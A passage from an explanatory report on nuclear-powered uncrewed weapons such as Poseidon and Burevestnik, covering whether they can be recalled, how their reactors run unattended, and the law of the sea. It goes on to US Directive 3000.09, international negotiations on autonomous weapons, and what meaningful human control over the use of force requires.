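There is little outside confirmation of the October test. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has stated that Russia tested both weapons in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). That supports Putin's claim that a test took place but provides no information about the reactor. Poseidon's claimed top speed also varies between reports. 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), which relays the Russian newspaper Izvestia, gives 60 to 70 knots, while Russian reports cited by Newsday give 200 kilometres an hour, or about 108 knots.

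As of March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues did not believe Poseidon was operational. The Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry up to six Poseidons, began sea trials in August and has not yet joined the fleet, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*. Russian commentators expect the first Poseidons to go on patrol before 2030.

### Can anyone call it back?

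Russia hasn't explained publicly what control its officers keep over either weapon after launch. The best clue comes from Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert quoted by 凤凰网, who says Poseidon can wait motionless in the ocean and start its mission when it receives a signal. If he's right, the vehicle can receive at least one order underwater.

A one-way order of this kind is technically possible. Russia has a transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that uses extremely low frequencies, which penetrate deep water but carry only a few characters at a time. A submerged vehicle could trail a long wire to pick up the signal. The same channel could carry an order to stop, but whether Poseidon is designed to act on one isn't public. Poseidon couldn't transmit on that channel, so headquarters wouldn't know whether a recall had worked.

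Radio reaches a missile in the air much more easily than a vehicle underwater. However, an enemy could jam any receiver that accepts recall orders or send it false ones, so Burevestnik's designers had a reason to leave it out.

The Poseidon's default behavior when orders stop arriving is also unknown. After a month on patrol without orders, it might stay where it is, return, sink itself or attack. Its designers must have chosen one of these. The choice matters more than a Reaper's lost-link setting, because a Reaper can't fire without a command from its crew.

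### Starting up and changing speed

A reactor on a vehicle with nobody aboard has to start, match its power to the vehicle's needs, detect faults, shut down, get rid of heat and stay safe if its owner loses it. Civilian and space projects have made much more progress on some of these tasks than on others.

To start a reactor, an operator or controller withdraws control rods or moves other parts until the chain reaction sustains itself. Power then grows exponentially:

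P = P₀ × e^(t/τ)

P₀ is the initial power, t is the elapsed time, and τ is the time power takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Going from 1 watt to 10 megawatts is a ten-million-fold increase, which takes 16τ, or about eight minutes if τ is 30 seconds. A controller that lets τ get much shorter risks a surge that damages the fuel.

Newsday reports Putin's claim that Burevestnik's reactor starts in minutes, while a submarine's takes hours. This is physically plausible, because a submarine's crew spends much of those hours warming pipes evenly and checking equipment. SNAP-10A showed in 1965 that a reactor can start with nobody near it.

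Engineers also understand well how to match a reactor's power to demand, because physical effects in the core can make most of the adjustment. In March 2018, NASA and the US nuclear weapons agency ran a small reactor called KRUSTY in Nevada for 28 hours. When engineers changed how much heat they drew from the reactor, its power changed to match without anyone adjusting the controls.

KRUSTY produced only a few kilowatts, though, and a fast torpedo would need far larger changes in power. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going from 10 knots to 70 takes about 343 times as much (7³). A weapon that travels slowly and quietly, then accelerates to full speed, would need its reactor to increase power by nearly that much, perhaps within minutes.

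### Noticing that something is wrong

Fault detection is the least developed step. MIT's *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* describes the research of Lauren Fortier, who supervised reactor operations on a US aircraft carrier and found many of them extremely manual. For her master's degree, completed in 2025, she built a supervisory control system and tested it on a simulator. Her doctoral work extends this to a system that would work out the steps to reach an operator's objective instead of following a fixed procedure.

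Her software is a finite state automaton, a program that is always in one of a limited number of defined states and moves between them when specified events occur. For a pump, the states might be "off", "starting", "running" and "failed". If the pump doesn't reach its normal speed within ten seconds, the program moves from "starting" to "failed" and switches on the spare. An inspector can read through every transition in advance. Fortier has ruled out machine learning for now because engineers can't yet properly check that such software will work as intended.

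The drawback of that caution is that the program can respond only to events its designers defined, and it depends on its instruments. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck and misleading readings kept operators from recognizing the problem, even though they were at the plant. Software that relied on the same readings could make the same mistake, and an uncrewed vehicle would have nobody aboard to check the valve.

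Fortier also plans for people to take over when the automation fails. This is realistic for the small, remote power stations she has in mind, but there would be nobody to take over on a submerged Poseidon.

### Shutting down and cooling

Automatic shutdown is old technology, and some reactors reduce their power even if no equipment acts. On 3 April 1986, engineers at the EBR-II reactor in Idaho disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. As the core heated, it expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died down. The liquid sodium around the core carried the remaining heat away by convection. That afternoon the engineers repeated the experiment, this time cutting off the plant's route for removing heat. The reactor was unharmed in both tests.

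In a nuclear-powered weapon, the difficulty is deciding when to shut down the reactor. If an uncrewed vehicle can't restart its own reactor, every emergency shutdown (scram) ends the mission, even one triggered by a false alarm. Designers who care most about reaching the target therefore have an incentive to set very wide shutdown limits.

A reactor continues to produce decay heat after it shuts down. Poseidon is surrounded by cold seawater, but a Burevestnik that crashes on land loses the airflow that cooled its reactor, and the core could melt. The Norwegian Intelligence Service expects dangerous radiation from such a crash to stay within a few kilometres of the impact.

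Keeping Poseidon ready while it waits on patrol could be harder than running it. Dawn reports that experts think it may have a liquid-metal-cooled reactor. If the coolant is the lead-bismuth mixture that froze in the Soviet Alfa-class submarines, something has to keep it above 125°C for months in near-freezing water, or melt it again before the vehicle can start. A sodium-potassium alloy, which SNAP-10A used, stays liquid in water that cold but reacts violently with it. Russia hasn't said which coolant it chose.

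### If the vehicle is lost

At the end of its life, each of the Soviet satellites was supposed to push its reactor into a higher orbit, where it would stay for centuries. In January 1978 this failed on Kosmos 954, which fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris over a huge area of snow. Later satellites had a backup that ejected the core so that it would burn up in the atmosphere.

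In a reactor on the seabed, seawater leaking into a small, dense core could restart a chain reaction that the control rods had stopped, because water slows neutrons and so helps them split uranium. Designers can prevent this with extra neutron absorbers, but they have to plan for it. The Barents Observer says Burevestnik's core contains highly enriched uranium, which someone who found it might want for a bomb. If Poseidon uses the same fuel, a lost one would contain both highly enriched uranium and a complete warhead.

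A beacon would help the owner find a lost vehicle first, but it would also help others find it. The deaths in 2019 show that recovery is dangerous even for the owner.

### Why a power station is a poor test for a torpedo

Most civilian work on unattended reactors concerns small, stationary power stations. If one has trouble, it can shut down and wait for an engineer. It also stays level, which matters because convection depends on hot liquid rising above cold liquid. A reactor that cools itself when upright may not do so in a vehicle pitched nose-down. Mukhi, Fielding and Carlucci (2024), in *Overcoming Challenges to Nuclear-Maritime Applications*, expect that reactors on commercial vessels will face several difficulties that land-based ones don't, and will have to be shown to handle them.

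MarineLink's *Safeguarding Security on Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2025) summarises three proposals for nuclear merchant ships. DNV, a company that certifies ships, wants reactors to withstand collision, grounding, sabotage and piracy, with a high level of remote monitoring. Lloyd's Register, another certifier, wants several layers of barriers and personnel to stop intruders. A handbook from an MIT consortium describes a backup motor that would start in about two minutes and bring the ship to port without its reactor. DNV would allow some autonomous functions, but all three sets of measures depend on a communication link, guards or a friendly port, none of which is available to a weapon that hides from everyone while it is under way.

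Nuclear-powered vehicles are also harder to test. The US Air Force can fly a collaborative combat aircraft, land it, inspect it and fly it again the next day. Fresh uranium fuel is only slightly radioactive, but after a reactor has run at power, its core is dangerous to approach. Each realistic test of Poseidon therefore leaves a radioactive object that somebody has to recover or abandon.

In other respects, the weapon's reactor has fewer requirements to meet than a power station's. It needs to run for days instead of decades, it can do without most of the shielding that protects a crew, and nobody expects it to survive the attack. Russia could therefore have a working Poseidon long before any regulator would license an unattended reactor on a cargo ship. A successful run would show that the reactor can drive the vehicle, which is a much lower standard than being safe to run unattended near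 other countries' coasts.

### Who controls the warhead?

Everything so far concerns the reactor, and would apply even if a Poseidon carried cameras instead of a nuclear warhead. A battery-driven torpedo with a nuclear warhead would have no reactor but would still raise every question about nuclear use. Stopping the reactor doesn't disarm the warhead, and a vehicle with a perfectly reliable reactor can deliver a warhead that nobody wants to use any more.

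Governments have made three main commitments to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. They apply to the weapons, however the vehicle moves.

| Commitment | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political promise; none of the three appears to have withdrawn it |
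| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi after meeting in Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise; neither government appears to have withdrawn it |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, signed in December 2024 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision | Statute; remains law unless Congress changes it |

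These commitments differ in strength. Section 1638 states a policy and sets no penalty for breaking it, but a president can't cancel it alone. The United States also put the 2022 promise into that year's Nuclear Posture Review, which a later administration can replace. The Lima statement has no agreed way to check compliance, and Biden left office two months after making it. If a new government doesn't comment on such a statement, that is only weak evidence that it considers itself bound.

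Russia doesn't appear to have made a comparable promise, but Kristensen and colleagues report that a launch order from Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. This requirement applies before launch and guards against one person acting alone.

### What human control means over three days

None of these commitments clearly requires that a weapon be recallable. A ballistic missile can't be called back either, and every government in the table has them. If a president orders a strike and software guides the weapon to its target, people have made the decision in the sense of the Lima statement. The 2022 wording goes further and also covers actions critical to carrying out the decision. A very strict reading would rule out the guidance computer in a Trident missile, which the United States and Britain can't have meant.

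Poseidon would take much longer to arrive than an intercontinental missile, which flies for about half an hour. El Cronista gives Poseidon's claimed range as 10,000 kilometres, which would take 77 hours at 70 knots, and longer if it moved slowly to avoid detection. In that time the two sides could agree a ceasefire, or learn that a false warning had prompted the launch. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear use means little during those three days if nobody can stop the weapon. Applied sensibly, the promise should require a way to do so, although the texts don't explicitly require one.

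Gazzetta's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα* reports that William Alberque, a former arms control official, has suggested Poseidon could in theory stay at sea for a long time. Its warhead would then leave port before anyone had decided to use it. Crewed missile submarines also carry warheads on patrol, but their officers have to check a launch order and act on it. On a waiting Poseidon, software would have to judge whether the order was genuine. Section 1638 addresses that step for American weapons, though the United States has no vehicle of this kind.

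A fault could be dangerous even if the warhead stayed safe. If a navigation error took a patrolling Poseidon towards another country's coast, that country would have to guess whether it was under attack, possibly without any way to ask.

### Is a vessel without a crew a warship?

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to belong to a state's armed forces, carry marks that show its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

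On the strict reading, a vessel with nobody aboard does not meet the last condition. This reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, and the diplomats who agreed on them in 1982 were thinking of ships with sailors. It would have serious consequences in wartime, because the traditional law of naval war allows only warships to carry out attacks at sea.

The broader reading is based on the rule's purpose. The wording goes back to a 1907 convention on merchant ships that navies converted for war. Governments wanted an accountable person in command of every armed ship, so that private raiders couldn't pass as warships. An officer and crew who control a vessel from ashore are as subject to military discipline as people on board. This seems the better argument for a remotely operated boat like the Magura. It's weaker for a vehicle that spends weeks out of contact, since its "crew" would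 be people who wrote a plan and can no longer change it.

Whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship matters less for protection against seizure. Article 96 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives immunity on the high seas to any ship that a state uses only for non-commercial government service. When China took an American underwater drone in 2016, the United States claimed immunity for it. China returned it within days, but that didn't settle whether the drone was legally a ship.

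Burevestnik is a missile, so Article 29 does not apply to it. Poseidon may not be a warship either. If a submarine fires it at a target, it resembles a torpedo, and the legal question is whether the submarine is a warship, which it plainly is. But a Poseidon that waits in the ocean for months behaves more like a vessel or a mine. A 1971 treaty that Russia has joined bans placing nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond a coastal zone. American negotiators said at the time that submersible vehicles resting on the bottom would count as ships and would not violate the treaty. Russia could use that argument for a Poseidon resting on the seabed, but it would then be calling the vehicle a ship and would have to explain who was in command.

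## What human control do military rules require over weapons?

An officer can command a warship and still leave much of an attack to software. Separate rules determine how much, and the most detailed published ones are probably in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. This internal policy governs how the US armed forces design, test, buy and use weapons that do some of their own targeting. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, rewrote it in January 2023, and can change it without asking Congress.

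### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects a target or a "specific target group", and the weapon is intended to attack nothing else. Software may still find, track and rank objects, choose when to fire, and guide the missile.

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once somebody has activated it. The directive still counts a weapon as autonomous if operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but calls it "operator-supervised". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to having a human in the loop, and operator-supervised ones to having a human on the loop.

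If American forces fielded the weapons described earlier, the directive would apply to them roughly as follows.

| Weapon | Who picks the individual target | Category | Needs senior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a TFL-1 module | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Collaborative combat aircraft that fires only when a person authorises the shot | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base | Software, unless the crew vetoes | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
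| Radar-hunting munition without a data link | Software | Autonomous | Yes |
| Hornet sent to search an area for trucks | Software | Autonomous | Yes |

The directive does not cover mines, although a landmine scores 10 on the ten-level scale. It also excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and munitions that an operator guides by hand, including the laser-guided missiles that a Reaper fires.

Under the directive, a weapon with an autonomous mode doesn't count as purely semi-autonomous, even if its crews leave that mode off. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack while an operator only watches, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator decides whether to engage each target. Under this rule, a software update that added an autonomous mode to a collaborative combat aircraft would move the aircraft from the second row of the table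 to the group that needs approval.

The border between the categories is least clear for target groups. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class, such as any tank of a certain model, is too broad. Just Security describes a swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. If the drones search that area and attack any tank they find, they may hit vehicles that the commander never selected. The directive doesn't settle whether the commander's original selection still covers such attacks.

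### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central rule is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The United States told other governments in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, gives the example of a counter-drone weapon under heavy attack, which may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city.

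The rule doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Suppose an American commander wants to use the radar-hunting munition. Staff study where enemy and friendly radars are, and the commander chooses an area 20 kilometres across and a half-hour period in which they expect no friendly or civilian radar of a matching type. The munition takes off, detects a signal and dives. Nobody approved that dive, but the commander exercised judgement over the use of force before launch. If testing and senior officials have confirmed that the munition behaves as intended, this use can satisfy the directive.

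After launch, the weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A munition without a data link can't receive that input, so it has to end the attack by itself, for instance by flying into empty ground when the half hour is up.

Even with a semi-autonomous weapon, one human decision can cover several attacks. If an operator selects a flotilla of six boats as a target group, software may then decide which boat to hit first and when.

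### Switching the weapon on and off

The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand. They must show the weapon's state and make clear which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take. The directive also requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. These are sensible safeguards against mode confusion. A display that stated what the system would do next might have helped the Patriot officer who readied the launchers in 2003 and so started an attack on a friendly aircraft.

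For software that uses AI, the directive adds the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The text doesn't specify whether an operator must be able to do this after the link fails. A weapon that detects its own fault and shuts down might satisfy the principle. The Lieber Institute's article goes further, stating that operators must in practice retain the ability to intervene and override. That fairly describes an operator-supervised weapon, but the directive doesn't clearly require it of every autonomous weapon.

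Taken literally, the definition of "operator-supervised" is demanding, because the operator must be able to stop the attack before unacceptable damage occurs. UNIDIR's study puts the Patriot's veto window at 10 seconds, which would meet the definition only if a crew could recognise a wrong target in that time.

### Testing and senior approval

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has to pass realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, for example by jamming or using decoys. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and check that later software changes haven't weakened the safety features. The aim is to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. The directive states that an acceptable level doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve only by never attacking.

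Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, at two points.

1. **Before formal development:** The Pentagon's heads of policy and of research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
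2. **Before fielding:** The head of acquisition takes the place of the head of research. The three officials check the test results, the operators' training, the displays and the finished legal review. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

If the armed forces later change the weapon's algorithms, targets, mission or operating environment so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, they have to repeat both steps. For aircraft with monthly software updates, somebody has to judge each month whether the change is big enough to require this.

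The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from these approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if their targets are equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same targeting category
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

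The second exemption exists because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond and usually has nobody in it. But the exemption also covers much of what a Patriot does, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were two of the best-documented mistaken attacks by a highly automated weapon. Those aircraft were equipment with people inside. Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and allow for human judgement, so strict testing could catch the same fault. Urgency is a weaker justification for the third exemption, because losing an uncrewed boat costs money but kills nobody aboard.

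The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver doesn't cover the testing requirements or the rule on human judgement. The public record doesn't show whether anyone has used the waiver or which weapons have passed the review. Just Security found neither reports nor an official denial that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets.

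### Do the Pentagon's projects follow its guidelines?

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's 2021 memo on responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the memo's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

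Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these gaps are. Some of the projects were also in early stages, and some were not weapons. The answers about monitoring are still a concern, because Directive 3000.09 relies on monitoring to detect when a weapon's surroundings have changed enough to require new tests. The office that teaches the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

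### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. No revised directive appears to have been public by 2 December, when Vincent reported new deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command without mentioning a revised directive. The Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the new version. Until a new version is published, the 2023 version is the latest public statement of the rules.

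The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version could contain. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make sure AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it keeps commanders accountable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to having a human on the loop than a human in the loop. It doesn't include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon has no instruction to keep or remove it.

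A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths if it shortened testing or reviews. He also warned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting people in a country that hosts American forces, in the hope that the country would then close its bases or airspace to them. The directive's existing tests against tampering are the obvious defence against this.

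Congress may take some of the choice away from the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the human-judgement rule and the existing review process into its draft of the annual defence act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists several requirements that are more specific than the directive:

- human supervision and a way to intervene or end an attack
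- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- records of what the weapon selected and why
- a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Read literally, its requirements for supervision and intervention could rule out munitions without a data link. The committee probably did not intend this, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A statute would remain in force even if the Pentagon changed its policy, and the register would give investigators evidence that they now rarely have. The draft's value also depends on testing by the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

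The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the bill wasn't final in early October. It adds that the president can create the Autonomous Warfare Command under existing law, though the budget and purchasing powers planned for it may need legislation. The organisers' memo of 30 November similarly says that the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The Army's guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year. If those weapons select their own targets, they will be an early test of whatever review process then applies.

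### When the AI starts the action

In June 2026 Bloomberg News reported, in an article that NDTV republished, that the Pentagon had approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

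A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This can be consistent with the passage in the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the passage concerns the future. But the official didn't define "critical" or make any commitment about future practice. The statement about targets also applies only to AI, a term that may exclude older automatic weapons such as the Patriot.

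The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Doctrine can't exempt a weapon from Directive 3000.09.

The directive, however, doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, so software could do much of the targeting without being covered. For example, a program that scans a thousand images and proposes 50 targets to a pilot, who then fires an ordinary missile, may fall outside the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, from combining sensor data to selecting targets and deciding when to strike. This would close the gap, but it could also require senior review of software that only plots radar contacts on a map. The definition would therefore need a threshold, perhaps whether the software recommends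 particular targets.

Limits on autonomous weapons have also become a contract issue. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might be critical for national defence but today's frontier models weren't reliable enough to power them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and by late September an appeals court had upheld the decision, according to a headline carried with C4ISRNET's *A new performance evaluation metric, and long-range delivery drones* (2026). The June memorandum now directs agencies to ensure, by contract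 or otherwise, that no company can disable or alter an AI system the forces depend on without government approval.

### Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

Other governments have published much less than the United States. Britain's main statement is a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on it beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. The British requirement is very close in substance to the American rule. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. The government declined, so it is hard to check which weapons the policy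 covers.

China supports banning only a very narrow class of weapons, which few commanders would want. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, work without human control throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. The radar-hunting munition doesn't learn, so it would fall outside this description. In a 2022 paper, China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time. If China applies that second condition to its own weapons, it is stricter than anything the American directive clearly requires, but no public evidence shows whether China does so.

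Russia opposes a treaty. In its papers for the same talks, it accepts that people should keep control over weapons and mentions limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to switch a weapon off, but it leaves the form of control to each government. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia fielded a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025, and Just Security reports that the weapon can apparently find, select and attack targets without an operator. The claim comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. If it is accurate, the V2U might still comply with Russia's position, since Russia could argue that choosing the search area was enough control.

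Ukraine has endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text from 2023. Among other things, governments that endorse it commit to being able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Ukraine's defence ministry also says that a human makes the decision on use. A drone that keeps attacking after jamming has cut its link is hard to reconcile with a literal commitment to deactivation. Ukraine could reply that the drone is doing what its pilot intended, so its behaviour is not unintended.

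These texts have more in common than the diplomatic arguments suggest. All four governments accept some human role, and none insists that a person approve each attack. They differ mainly in what they would let an international agreement require.

### From Geneva's draft to the November conference

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group on the subject has met since 2017, and in 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which state that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. As of March 2026, there was still no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

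The group began working on a draft in 2024 and revised it from session to session. By March 2026 more than 70 countries wanted a binding standard, and several wanted the draft to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" from a weapon's design through its use. According to the Lieber Institute's article, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

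For example, a commander who studies the area carefully before launching the radar-hunting munition has exercised judgement and care. Nobody can influence the munition after launch, so whether the commander also has control depends on what control means. Britain's policy would count the limits set before launch as a form of control, but a government that takes control to mean the power to stop an attack would not.

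The group reached consensus in September on a report containing "elements for an instrument", but left its legal status open. Human Rights Watch (2026) and the Turkish broadcaster Anews both describe the report, but neither quotes its wording on human judgement and control, so it is unclear from their accounts how far the American objection changed the March draft. Since the group works by consensus, the United States must at least have let the final wording pass.

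Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, agreed on a weaker mandate, under which the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

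Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a mandate to produce an instrument, not just discuss one, but any government that dislikes the result can still block it in 2028.

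Many countries support a treaty, but some of the most important ones don't. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, Anews reports. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty at the November conference. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### The case for a treaty

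Humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. The Red Cross argues that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may be unable to meet these duties, because they don't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and limits on the rest.

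A treaty could turn the general duties into specific limits that an outsider can understand. The duty to "take feasible precautions" lets a commander decide whether a drone may search for ten minutes or ten hours. A rule that caps the search time or keeps such weapons out of towns would be easier to teach and enforce. The UN's human rights office also warns that without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get. A treaty wouldn't bind criminals, but it could reduce the number of factories and stockpiles they could buy or steal from.

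Another argument for a treaty is that national rules are easier to change. In the past year, a president ordered a rewrite of the main American rule in one sentence of a memorandum, with a 90-day deadline. Countries can leave treaties too, but they have to do it openly and usually after a notice period.

Existing rules can also allow cursory human approval of targets. The Lieber Institute's article, which is largely sympathetic to the American position, cites accounts of Israel's Lavender software in Gaza. Lavender proposed tens of thousands of people as targets, operators often spent about 20 seconds on each, and the software reportedly had an error rate of 10 percent. A missile aimed this way would be semi-autonomous by the American definition because an operator selected the target, and it would therefore need no senior approval. The proposed treaties might not address this problem either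 if they cover only weapons that select targets without human input.

### The case for relying on existing law

The United States argues that humanitarian law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that commanders, operators and designers remain accountable however the weapon works. It also argues that no single standard could suit a ship's missile defence, a torpedo and a drone over a city. Adversaries who ignored a treaty would gain an advantage over countries that followed it.

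The objection to a single standard is strong against a rule that an operator must approve every shot, which would make some missile defences useless. The Lieber Institute's article warns that a rigid requirement of meaningful human control could keep operators in "constant manual mode". The objection is much weaker against current proposals. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others, which could still allow a ship to shoot down missiles automatically.

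Relying on existing law also means relying on each government to review its own weapons. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States never joined the protocol but does these reviews under its own policy. Only a minority of countries are known to do them regularly, and they seldom publish the results.

Verification is a more serious problem for a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see whether a loitering munition needs an operator's approval to attack, and a software update can change that. Battlefield evidence may not settle the question either. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, but the manufacturer disputed this.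 Compulsory records of each attack, like those in the Senate's draft, would help investigators if the government concerned handed them over.

Supporters could also take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. A group of governments also went outside the same Geneva convention to negotiate a ban on landmines, which they agreed in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but many other countries destroyed their stockpiles. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the ban because they feared a Russian attack.

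## Does a supervising operator really control the use of force?

A rule that requires human control of weapons may not settle whether a person who approves targets on a screen has that control. The usual standard, "meaningful human control", requires people to have enough understanding of a use of force, influence over it and responsibility for it. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013 and wanted such control over "individual attacks" (Wood, 2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*). Many governments liked the phrase, but by 2018 nobody had explained in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

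### Tracking and tracing

Tracking requires a weapon system to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. The "system" here includes the operator, the display and the software. If a commander has good reason not to attack when children are near the target, the attack has to stop if any are there.

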